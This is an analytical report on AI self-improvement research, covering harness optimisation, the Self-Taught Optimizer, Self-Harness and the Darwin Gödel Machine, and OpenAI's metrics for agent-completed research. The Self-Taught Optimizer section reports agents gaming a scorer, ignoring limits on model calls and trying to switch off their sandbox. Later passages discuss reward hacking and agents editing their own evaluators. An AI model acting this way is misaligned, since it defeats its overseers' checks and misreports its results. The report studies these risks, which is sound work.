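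OpenAI estimates that its models' changes shrank the circuitry of Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13% and its matrix unit by about 10%. The vector unit applies one operation to a whole list of numbers, and the matrix unit multiplies matrices. Tests on the manufactured chips confirmed that the new circuits worked.

OpenAI then tried the method on chips from AMD, whose engineers had already heavily optimised the designs. Its models rewrote the code that describes the circuits in important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor. Individual blocks improved by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area, although the title of *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) suggests that the whole processor improved by that much. For AMD's next flagship central processor, the gains were below 10%. OpenAI estimates that the graphics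 work achieved in under five months what would normally take about a year.

AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and plans to use others in later versions. This is better evidence of useful work than OpenAI's assessment of its research intern, because a chip company has its own engineers to check a circuit and loses a great deal of money if it manufactures a bad one. But the task suited AI unusually well, since the models started with a working design and had clear measures of improvement.

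The chip work contributes to AI research only indirectly. OpenAI did not design Jalapeño to train new models, and it still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). But research agents run on inference, so a cheaper inference chip would let OpenAI run more of them for the same money.

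## How does Weng expect self-improvement to begin?

In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026), Weng predicts that AI systems will first improve themselves by rewriting their harnesses rather than their weights. She wrote the essay while still at Thinking Machines Lab, so it reflects her own thinking rather than OpenAI's plans. In *Lilian Weng summarizes 35 papers on Harness Engineering for RSI* (2026), the newsletter Latent Space interpreted it at the time as a hint about Thinking Machines' plans.

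### The harness before the weights

Weng allows for two kinds of self-improvement. A model could change its own weights directly, or it could improve how its developer trains and deploys models, so that its successor is better. She includes deployment because the layer between a raw model and the world "seems to be as important as the model's raw intelligence", citing the success of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

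Weng finds it hard to forecast how much RSI will depend on harnesses, but she expects an automatic process to optimise the harness first, leaving it with fewer hand-written rules and more general mechanisms. A mature harness will then let agents do research on the models themselves. The resulting smarter models will keep harnesses from becoming too elaborate.

This order is plausible because an agent can test a change to a harness without a training run and undo it if the score falls. The cause is harder to find when a newly trained model turns out worse.

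Weng also expects models to absorb much of what harnesses now do. She compares this to prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests to a model. Prompting tricks mattered less as training improved, but people still had to specify their goals, constraints and context. Similarly, she thinks models will still need an interface to outside tools and information.

### Three patterns in harness design

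Weng compares a harness to an operating system, which hides complicated machinery behind a simple interface. She recommends simple, general designs that borrow from existing software practice, since models have learned a lot about that practice from their training data. She describes three patterns that recur in current agents.

In workflow automation, the model plans, acts, checks the result and revises its work in a loop until it reaches the goal. The loop may include asking the user to clarify a vague request. The model also analyzes records of its own failures, so it does more than follow a fixed template.

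Another pattern is to use the file system as memory. A long experiment produces far more text than fits in a model's context window, the limited amount it can take in at once. So the harness keeps logs, code changes and notes in files, and the model opens only what it needs. Reading and editing files is a basic skill for a coding model, so this kind of memory improves as models do.

Agents can also use sub-agents and background jobs to do several things at once. For example, the main agent might start sub-agents to test three hypotheses while a training run continues. It then has to read their logs, cancel failing jobs and combine the results. Weng advises storing the sub-agents' output in files rather than in a temporary chat, so the main agent can resume after an interruption.

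### From better prompts to better optimisers

Weng orders the research on improving harnesses by what each method changes: the instructions in a prompt, structured context, the workflow, the harness code, and finally the optimiser's own code. She argues that as models get better, they can take on the later targets in this list.

If an agent often finishes its work without saving the results file, the simplest optimiser rewrites the prompt to include a reminder to save it. GEPA, one of the systems in Weng's survey, uses a model to analyse records of trial and error and propose new wording.

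An optimiser that works on context would record the lesson for later use. Agentic Context Engineering keeps a playbook of short numbered entries. One component attempts tasks, another draws lessons from the attempts, and a third adds or changes individual entries. The method never rewrites the whole playbook, because repeated rewriting tends to shorten the text and lose detail. A later method, Meta Context Engineering, also improves the rules for managing the playbook. An inner loop finds the best context under a given set of rules, and an outer loop looks for the rules that score best on separate validation tasks.

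At the workflow level, the fix could be an extra step that checks whether the file exists. The AFlow system represents a workflow as a graph of model calls joined by program logic, and searches through possible changes to it. Meta-Harness lets a coding agent write a whole new harness. The agent can look through the source code, scores and logs of every earlier candidate, so it might change how the harness saves files.

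The last target is the program that searches for these fixes. Improving that program should make every later search more productive, which makes the process recursive.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues built an early system of this kind. At its centre is an "improver", a program *I* that takes a scoring function *u*, a first attempt at a solution *s* and a language model *M*, and returns a solution that should score higher:

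*s′* = *I*(*u*, *s*; *M*)

The first improver was deliberately simple. It asked the model for several better versions of the solution, scored them and returned the best. To compare one improver with another, the researchers defined its meta-utility, which is the average score of the solutions it produces over a set of tasks *D*:

*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*; *M*)), summed over every task (*u*, *s*) in *D*

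If an improver produces solutions that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on three tasks, its meta-utility is 0.6. An improver is itself a piece of code with a score, so it can work on its own code as it would on any other program:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁; *M*)

In each round, the current improver receives its own source code as the solution to improve and the meta-utility as the scoring function. The code it returns becomes the next improver. Zelikman and colleagues did not call this full RSI because the model *M* stays the same.

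They tested the method on a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, and some labels are wrong. A program has to work out the pattern and label new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, average scores rose over three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 proposed several known search strategies, such as keeping the best few solutions and developing each one. One improved version of the improver also did better than the original on five other kinds of problem without further changes. It scored 75% on a standard logic problem, compared with 21% for the original, but only 22% compared with 21% on an assignment problem similar to scheduling.

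Weaker models made the improver worse. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%, and the average fell. The model's ideas were mostly reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some of its changes did little harm to a short solution but badly damaged the improver's longer code. When most changes did harm, the best-scoring improver could be one that accidentally returned the original solution unchanged, and so couldn't improve anything, including itself. Weng concludes that a recursive structure isn't enough and that "intelligence is still the core".

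These models are long out of date, but the ways they cheated are still instructive. One program scored over 1,000% accuracy by returning its answers in an array of an unexpected shape, which made the scoring code count far too many matches. Before the researchers enforced limits on model calls, programs that ignored the limits did better, so the improver selected them. GPT-4 tried to switch off the sandbox, which restricted what its code could do, in 0.42% of 10,000 attempts, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.12%. A written warning made no significant difference for either model.

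### Self-Harness

Newer systems work on complete agents. In *Self-Harness* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model could repair the harness it runs in without help from people or a stronger model. They kept the model's weights fixed and started from a minimal harness with a short prompt and basic file and command tools.

The system first runs the agent on a set of tasks and records every step. It then gives each failure a signature with three parts: why the test rejected the result, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general habit lay behind it. It groups only failures with identical signatures, because similar failures can need different repairs. For instance, two agents may both run out of time, one because it keeps repeating a broken command and the other because it is waiting for a huge download.

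The same model then proposes several small edits to its harness, each aimed at one habit. It sees the groups of failures, the parts of the harness it may change, earlier edits and examples of behaviour worth keeping. The system tests every edit on the tasks that produced the failures and on a second set whose records the model never sees. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of tasks passed on the two sets, it accepts an edit only when

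Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0

The system therefore rejects an edit that gains five tasks on one set but loses one on the other. It then merges the accepted edits and starts again.

The repairs were specific to each model. MiniMax M2.5 tended to explore for too long and finish without producing the required file. Its new harness included instructions to create a first version early and, after 50 tool messages, to stop, summarise the information it had and take the smallest remaining step. In one task, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote a required script, had trouble editing it, then deleted it and stopped. With its new harness, it recreated the missing script and checked the output.

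Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, and the final harness scored higher than the first in all nine combinations. GLM-5 improved most, from 44% to 85% on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve several applications. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in public software projects, the same model rose only from 52% to 55.5%. Its gain on that benchmark's hidden tasks was one more success in 66 attempts.

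The acceptance rule would have rejected any edit that lowered the score on the hidden tasks, so those tasks were also not an independent test. A third set of tasks, not used to choose edits, would have been better.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Self-Harness builds only on changes that pass its tests, so it can miss an idea that helps only after a second change. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues addressed this by keeping an archive of agents. They also replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required with tests of each change on coding tasks.

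The archive starts with one agent. In each round the system picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The child first attempts ten tasks and goes on to larger sets only if it does well enough, so the researchers spend little money on bad agents.

Zhang and colleagues archived every child agent that ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Weng writes in her summary, incorrectly, that only agents with high enough scores join the archive. Performance dropped twice along the best agent's line of descent on SWE-bench, so a system that kept only improvements would have cut that line off.

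After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the modifications and did the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini did the Polyglot tasks. Neither model's weights changed. The modified agents edited individual passages instead of replacing whole files, and they made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best.

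The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, even as its descendants improved, and this version's gains tapered off early. This is some evidence that the improved agents were also better at improving agents, which the later ignition test on AIDE² could not establish. But the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyperagents*, a follow-up, made the procedure for modifying agents editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by the performance of whole family lines, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

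New models soon overtook these scores. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified with its initial harness. The setups differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a year of ordinary progress in models seems to have added more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's two weeks of searching. The two kinds of progress can also add up. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the evolved agent, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% in the original agent.

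### What still stands in the way

Weng lists seven obstacles to full RSI, starting with weak evaluators. All the systems above learn from tasks with a quick, clear score, but most research has no such score. There is no test suite for research taste, by which she means the judgement to frame a good problem, design an experiment and recognise which surprising results are worth pursuing.

Models may also be bad at abandoning ideas that don't work, because researchers mostly publish their successes and a model that learns from their papers sees few examples of someone giving up. Weng describes an experiment by Trehan and Chopra, who gave language models basic tools and four research ideas that experts had selected. Only one idea became a finished paper. The models declared success on noisy results, and when a method was hard to implement, they drifted towards a simpler and more familiar one.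 Weng wants harnesses to preserve failed attempts so that agents can tell which paths to rule out.

Other problems appear when a loop runs for a long time. An agent's memory keeps growing, and Weng thinks deciding what to keep in it should eventually become part of the model's own intelligence. Evolutionary methods tend to fill their populations with variants of one successful solution, even though the best path may look worse at first. An agent may also complete its current task in a way that makes the software harder to maintain for the hundreds of engineers who share it, and training in a sandbox rarely penalises this.

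The two remaining obstacles Weng describes are reward hacking and the role of people. An agent may overfit to its tests, exploit quirks of a benchmark or learn to produce what a particular judge model scores highly. Weng therefore argues that the evaluator and the permission controls "should likely sit outside the loop" that changes the harness. She wants hidden tests, audits of what the agent did and human review at important decisions. She writes that people should "move up the stack", staying involved but supervising at a higher level.

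The rule exists because an agent that can edit its own evaluator can raise its score most easily by changing the scoring, and one that can edit its permissions can remove the limits on its work. Weng compares a self-editing harness to a program that can edit the operating system it runs on.

However, an evaluator can be wrong even if the system can't change it. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, the program that scored over 1,000% exploited a mistake in the scoring code without changing the code. Weng therefore also asks for audits and human review, though she leaves open how much of that oversight people can automate.

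Her rule would also limit how open-ended (in Chen, Wang and Qu's sense) self-improvement could become. An agent could rewrite its mechanism for improvement but not its criteria, so people would have to keep improving the evaluator as the agents got better.

### Can models match human harness engineers?

A month after the essay, *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can do the work the essay describes. One model edits a harness, and another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, uses it to do tasks. The second model stays the same, so a better score should come from the harness. The first model has up to 20 rounds and 48 hours, and sees results only on 160 practice tasks. The final harness is then tested on 448 new tasks.

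OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, and came close to a set of harnesses that people had built for each type of work:

| Type of task | Starting harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's harness | Human-built harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| General agent tasks | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

Search accounts for about 13 of the 16.6 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained overall. The starting harness had a command line but no dedicated search tool, so the model built tools for searching the web and cleaning up the pages it found, which was useful but obvious. Office tasks, which need specialised procedures, hardly improved. Huang and colleagues chose tasks that respond to changes in the harness, so ordinary work would probably show smaller gains. They also ran each experiment only once.

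The models were less impressive as researchers. Several found a good design early and then made it worse. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to overall scores without working out why particular tasks had failed, and when a change helped one type of task but hurt another, it gave each type its own instructions. Its finished harness still kept adding text to the context without removing any, and its checker approved everything. One possible remedy is to get feedback from the agent that uses the harness. A system called HarnessCompass does this, according to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), and the agents' feedback revealed clumsy tools that the record of results had not.

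### Better harnesses or more attempts?

An optimiser that tries many harnesses on the same benchmark also attempts the same tasks many times, and some attempts will succeed by luck. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore gave simpler methods the same budget in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026). They retested a method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which had reported a rise from 69.7 to 77.0 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

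Wang and colleagues used three models and a corrected version of the benchmark. The starting harness solved 68.2% of tasks on average. After five rounds without access to test results, the evolved harness solved 67.4%. The starting harness solved 72.3% when it made five separate attempts and the model chose the best one. When test results were available, the evolved harness solved 69.7% on a single attempt, compared with 67.6% at the start. With five attempts it solved 79%, but simply revising each failed answer solved 87.1%.

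This is the most serious challenge to Weng's thesis, although Wang and colleagues did not repeat the original experiment exactly, because they switched off the part of the method that looks for ideas elsewhere. Repeated attempts also add work to every new task, whereas a laboratory can build a better harness once and use it thousands of times. But that advantage depends on the harness working on new tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that the improvements carried over only to a limited extent.

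In long games, however, adapting the harness beat repeated revision by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on the games in another benchmark. These games are hard and unfamiliar, and they give the agent detailed feedback as it plays. AI research is also hard and often unfamiliar, but its feedback is slower and less clear, so it is uncertain which result applies.

Small gains are also hard to tell from chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. GLM-5 gained only 3.5 points on that benchmark with Self-Harness. In the paper's own comparison of seven models, no harness was consistently the best. This supports the idea behind Self-Harness, that each model needs its own repairs, but it also means a laboratory can't assume an improved harness will suit its next model.

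### Does a better model write a better harness?

For harness improvement to compound, more capable models should be better at improving harnesses, or at least benefit more from the improvements. Lin and colleagues measured these two abilities separately in May, before Weng's essay appeared.

They first kept the working agents the same and changed which model wrote the updates to their harnesses. On any one benchmark, the best and worst of the seven models differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. On SkillsBench, updates by the small Qwen3.5-9B raised scores by 3.8 points, while updates by the far stronger Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 2.3. In one task, an agent kept forgetting to filter its data. Both models wrote essentially the same instructions for it, and either version fixed the problem.

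They then compared how much different agents gained. On SWE-bench Verified, the mid-strength Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. On SkillsBench, the strongest model opened its new instructions in about 96% of attempts. The weakest opened them in just 25%, and often stopped following them partway through. Lin and colleagues think the strongest models gained little because they could already do most of the tasks. That explanation fits the SWE-bench results, but on SkillsBench Opus 4.6 initially failed three-quarters of the tasks and still gained less than 6 points.

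The finding that every model writes equally useful updates may not hold for larger changes. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, final scores ranged from 35.9 for Gemma-4-31B to 46.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their models could rewrite the whole harness over many rounds, whereas those in Lin and colleagues' study could only update skills, prompts and stored notes. A model's ability probably matters more when it can make larger changes. This would fit the Self-Taught Optimizer's results, in which GPT-4 succeeded and weaker models failed.

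### From the harness to the weights

Later work partly supports Weng's prediction that models will absorb their harnesses. *Harness-Zero* (2026) describes a way to train the benefits of an elaborate harness into a model, which then runs with a minimal one. It also explains that a harness in fixed code goes out of date because the code relies on assumptions about the model's behavior that stop being true when the model changes. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) reports that agents can lose abilities they already had as their harnesses accumulate new tools, skills and helper agents.

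Agents may also be limited in what they can learn from a harness. According to *SIA*, changes to harnesses mostly fix ordinary software problems, such as misread output and failed commands, and rarely add reasoning about the subject itself. But in one example from *BOXBOX* (2026), which has agents speed up software, the revised harness made the agent alternate between measuring the old and new code whenever an apparent gain was close to the noise. This experimental technique could be useful in any kind of research.

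SIA tries to improve both the harness and the weights. After each round, a feedback agent looks at what happened and decides which of the two to change. Weng finds the direction interesting but the evidence provisional. The agent doing the tasks ran on a much weaker model than the agents improving it, and the systems SIA beat were too weak to show how it compares with other methods.

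## How much of OpenAI's research do agents complete?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, without anyone stepping in. This figure is not agents' share of all the company's research, because it covers only one length of task and excludes tasks that researchers kept for themselves. If researchers had delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, for example, agents would have completed 23% of all tasks of that length.

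The 46% comes from a report OpenAI published on 18 November. The company had published earlier measurements on 6 September, when it announced the research intern. In the November report, OpenAI classes agent use and how researchers spend their time as inputs to research, and lines of code and experiments as outputs. Treating agent use as an input makes sense, because a laboratory can run twice as many agents without learning more.

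### What the agents would cost a customer

OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The September figures cover most, but not all, of their use of coding agents. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI valued the median for October at $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen reports that some researchers reached $23,000.

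The broad definition of a researcher could lower the median by including project managers who rarely use agents, or raise it by including engineers who keep several agents monitoring the infrastructure.

OpenAI calculates these amounts from the prices it charges outside developers. Mink cautions in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that these list prices are not the company's real costs. The amounts would also rise if researchers switched to a more expensive model without otherwise changing how they work.

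Still, a fourfold rise in about two months is too large to be mainly due to prices. It also fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which Epoch AI published in early October, before the new figure came out. The programmer Willison (2026) guessed that a jump in late July came from researchers getting access to GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. If so, some of the growth came suddenly from a better model rather than from researchers gradually learning to use agents.

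### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked, according to the company. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent achieves. The ratio is equivalent to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates. In the November report, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, after an elevenfold increase.

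Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that the 3.1 figure measures running time, not discoveries, successful experiments or better models. It therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI does research three times as fast. One agent left running for 24 hours counts as three workdays. A researcher who leaves a single agent watching a training run almost reaches the August average in a day, though without the agent she might have spent half an hour looking at graphs.

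The total includes the hours of every agent running in parallel, including sub-agents. If four agents try different solutions to the same problem and the researcher keeps one, the hours of all four count. More than two in three researchers have four or more agents running at once at some point on a typical day, according to the November report. Across the whole company, OpenAI found that by June users at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work (7.5 agent-workdays) in a day, which requires running at least three agents at once.

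The measure can also understate what agents do. If an agent takes 20 minutes to write a program that would take a person two days, it has used 0.04 agent-workdays. A faster model would use less, so OpenAI's ratio could fall in a month when its agents got more done.

Agent-workdays are therefore useful mainly as a sign of how heavily researchers rely on agents. They are easy to misread because OpenAI's September report refers to agent-workdays "of effort". The company's finance chief repeated the phrase in an essay for OpenAI about the work that AI makes worthwhile for businesses, and used the researchers as an example of what customers could do.

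### How OpenAI judges success

To check whether this running time produced results, OpenAI used the same AI classifier that it used to assess the research intern. The classifier judged each task's outcome and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI says such a measure could be more useful than counting code but is complex to develop and validate. The September report gives no error rate for the classifier.

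OpenAI uses the time estimates as a stand-in for difficulty. Time and difficulty often go together, but simple relabelling can take a day, and an expert can find a subtle bug in ten minutes. The estimates can also be wrong. If the classifier mistakes many one-hour tasks for three-hour tasks, agents will appear better at three-hour tasks than they are.

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, another OpenAI study from this year, also used automated estimates of human time. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours grew almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. This figure counts requests whether or not Codex completed them, so the research organisation's success rates are more informative.

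In its September graph of success over time, OpenAI left out points based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users, which is a reasonable way to reduce noise. It also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which is more of a problem. Suppose 60 of every 100 tasks have a clear outcome and agents succeed at 30 of them. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the rate for all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. OpenAI did not say in September how many tasks it had excluded. The excluded tasks probably include much open-ended research, since it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an idea is worth pursuing.

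Human help also complicates the success rates. Successes in the September report include tasks in which a researcher stepped in, as happened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intervention could be a one-word answer or a complete change of plan, and both count the same. The November rate for two-to-four-hour tasks counts as successes only those that agents finished unaided, so the two reports' rates are not directly comparable.

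### Success rates from March to October

Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to The Rundown AI.

An agent that fails half the time may still be useful, depending on how much time a failure wastes. A researcher might have a task that takes her three hours. She needs 15 minutes to explain it to an agent and another 15 to check the result, and if the agent fails, she does the whole task herself. At a 23% success rate, delegating takes 2.8 hours of her time on average, which is hardly worth the trouble. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, and at 79%, the rate OpenAI reports for monitoring training runs, it takes 1.1 hours.

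This assumes that she notices every failure. If she misses a wrong result, she may lose far more than the three hours she hoped to save. But she may be able to reuse part of a failed attempt, and she can do something else while the agent runs.

The same calculation shows why it matters that agents are better at some tasks than others. Delegating code that serves models to users, where the success rate is only 25%, would save her just 15 minutes. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, and it has to fit into a large system that other engineers are changing, so it is probably harder both to write and to check.

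The average success rate can rise without any agent improving if researchers delegate different tasks. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving code tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If monitoring grows from one task in ten to four in ten, the overall success rate rises from about 30% to 47%. This may have happened at OpenAI, where agents' monitoring work has grown notably this year. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks and part from stronger models.

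The change in the mix of tasks may also have lowered the agents' results. In September, OpenAI said researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. If October's three-hour tasks were vaguer or more ambitious than March's, the figures understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI could settle this by having its current agents redo a fixed sample of tasks from March. If researchers have just learned which tasks to delegate, OpenAI still gets more work done, but less of the gain comes from better models.

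Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, which is roughly level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Because Anthropic measures a share of all this work and OpenAI measures success on delegated tasks, comparing the 26% with the 46% doesn't show which company has automated more.

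### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose that agents triple the speed of 60% of a research project and leave the other 40% as it was. By the formula for Amdahl's law, the whole project goes

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/3) = 1.67

times as fast. A ten-week project had six weeks of work that agents could speed up, and these now take two. The other four weeks are unchanged, so the project takes six weeks. Even if agents did their part instantly, it would take four weeks, which is 2.5 times as fast as before. And if the team needs an extra week to check what the agents have done, the six weeks become seven and the gain falls to 1.43.

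The 60% and the tripling are illustrative because OpenAI has not published the figures needed to do this calculation for a real project. It does expect bottlenecks of this kind, though.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) likewise warn in *Science at the Frontier*, a study of academic scientists for OpenAI, that faster work on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain slow. They analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise something. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because they would finish tasks faster, but under the formula, finishing some tasks faster may not speed up discovery much.

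Checking results is likely to become a bottleneck as agents produce more of them. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day the company revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Many of the proofs had formal versions, which a computer can check. Most results in AI research can't be checked this way, so a person or another agent has to work out whether an apparent gain is real.

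Choosing what to investigate may be even harder to automate. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August article, describes a study in which the strongest agents performed poorly on open-ended AI research. The article calls this an unresolved bottleneck but leaves open whether RSI depends on resolving it. A laboratory might make a lot of progress by running thousands of well-defined experiments that people have chosen.

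In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, and they were also contributing code faster. OpenAI says the rise in experiments is correlated with the adoption of Codex, but adds that its computing power had also grown significantly. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments even without help from agents. To separate the two possible causes, OpenAI would have to compare researchers who have similar computing power but use agents to different degrees.

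More experiments or more lines of code may not mean more knowledge either. When an agent can set up an experiment in minutes, researchers have less reason to drop unpromising ones beforehand.

### What the researchers think of their agents

For the November report, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the most advanced agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI. If they meant that six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, agents let each person do 1.67 times as much. The bottleneck sum gives the same result, but only by coincidence. The question was hypothetical, and respondents might answer differently if they really had to lose four colleagues out of ten.

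In interviews, however, colleagues of the same researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning large amounts of poor-quality work. These views are compatible with the survey, because a team can value an assistant that writes most of its code without trusting it to decide which results matter.

OpenAI also asked where the ideas behind its latest models had come from. Interviewees credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. These interviews are the most direct evidence so far that agents contribute to the design phase of OpenAI's research as well as to building and running experiments. However, they cover a sample of ideas and rely on people's memories of who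 suggested what. An insight from a long exchange between a researcher and an agent may not have a single author.

OpenAI sells these agents, and it designed the measurements, applied them to its own staff and chose which results to publish. Outsiders can't inspect the sessions to check whether the tasks the classifier counted as successes actually succeeded. But OpenAI published the 25% success rate and the complaints about slop alongside the more impressive numbers. It also has a reason to measure its agents accurately, because overestimating them would waste expensive computing power on their mistakes. Selective emphasis therefore seems a greater risk than invented results.

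### Are the forecasts wrong?

Many forecasts of AI progress use the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a set of tasks and works out how long a task can take a person before a model's chance of success falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. Forecasters then extend the trend in time horizons, and some expect that within a year agents will complete tasks that would take a person years.

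The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks OpenAI's data contradict these forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with the results of delegated work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original version of *AI 2027*, an influential scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, the ratios were 111 and 114. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmark trend implies a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI. That estimate works out to about 12 minutes.

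Twelve minutes sounds far too short for agents that finish almost half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. But the success rates in the November report lead to a similar figure. Take 2.8 hours as a typical task in the shorter group and 5.7 hours, twice as long, as typical of the longer group. In October, success fell from 46% to 35% between them, which means that doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of success by about 0.63. If the same relation holds for short tasks, agents reach 80% success at about 16 minutes. The March figures can be treated in the same way:

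| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated horizon at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Calculated horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are rough because they lie far outside the range of the data, but they support Naam's claim that the horizon at 80% has grown much more slowly than forecasters predicted. The horizon at 50%, however, grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones.

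One possible reason is that some delegated tasks fail regardless of length. The request may be ambiguous, the agent may lack permission to open a file, or the researcher's idea may not work. Suppose 15% of tasks fail for such reasons. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others. A better model can do little to fix a missing permission, so the 80% horizon would stay short even as the model improved. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument.

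Benchmark designers remove most of these problems by writing clear instructions, supplying everything the model needs and choosing tasks that a computer can score. Naam recognises that this favours neat problems over messy work. The scoring may also be too generous. When METR (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, the agents often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it stood, because its tests, formatting or general quality were poor. Those agents are now well over a year out of date, but passing a test is still different from producing something a colleague would accept.

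The two kinds of horizon also measure task length differently. METR uses how long people take, whereas OpenAI's classifier estimates the time from a record of the session. And researchers don't delegate a random sample of their work. They may keep the hardest problems for themselves, which would make the agents look more capable than they are, or they may give agents difficult problems because they lose little if an attempt fails.

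The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also uncertain. The 26.7-hour time horizon is an estimate converted from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and any error in the conversion affects the ratio. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report published the day before Naam's essay, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, so his comparison does not rule out that Anthropic is far ahead.

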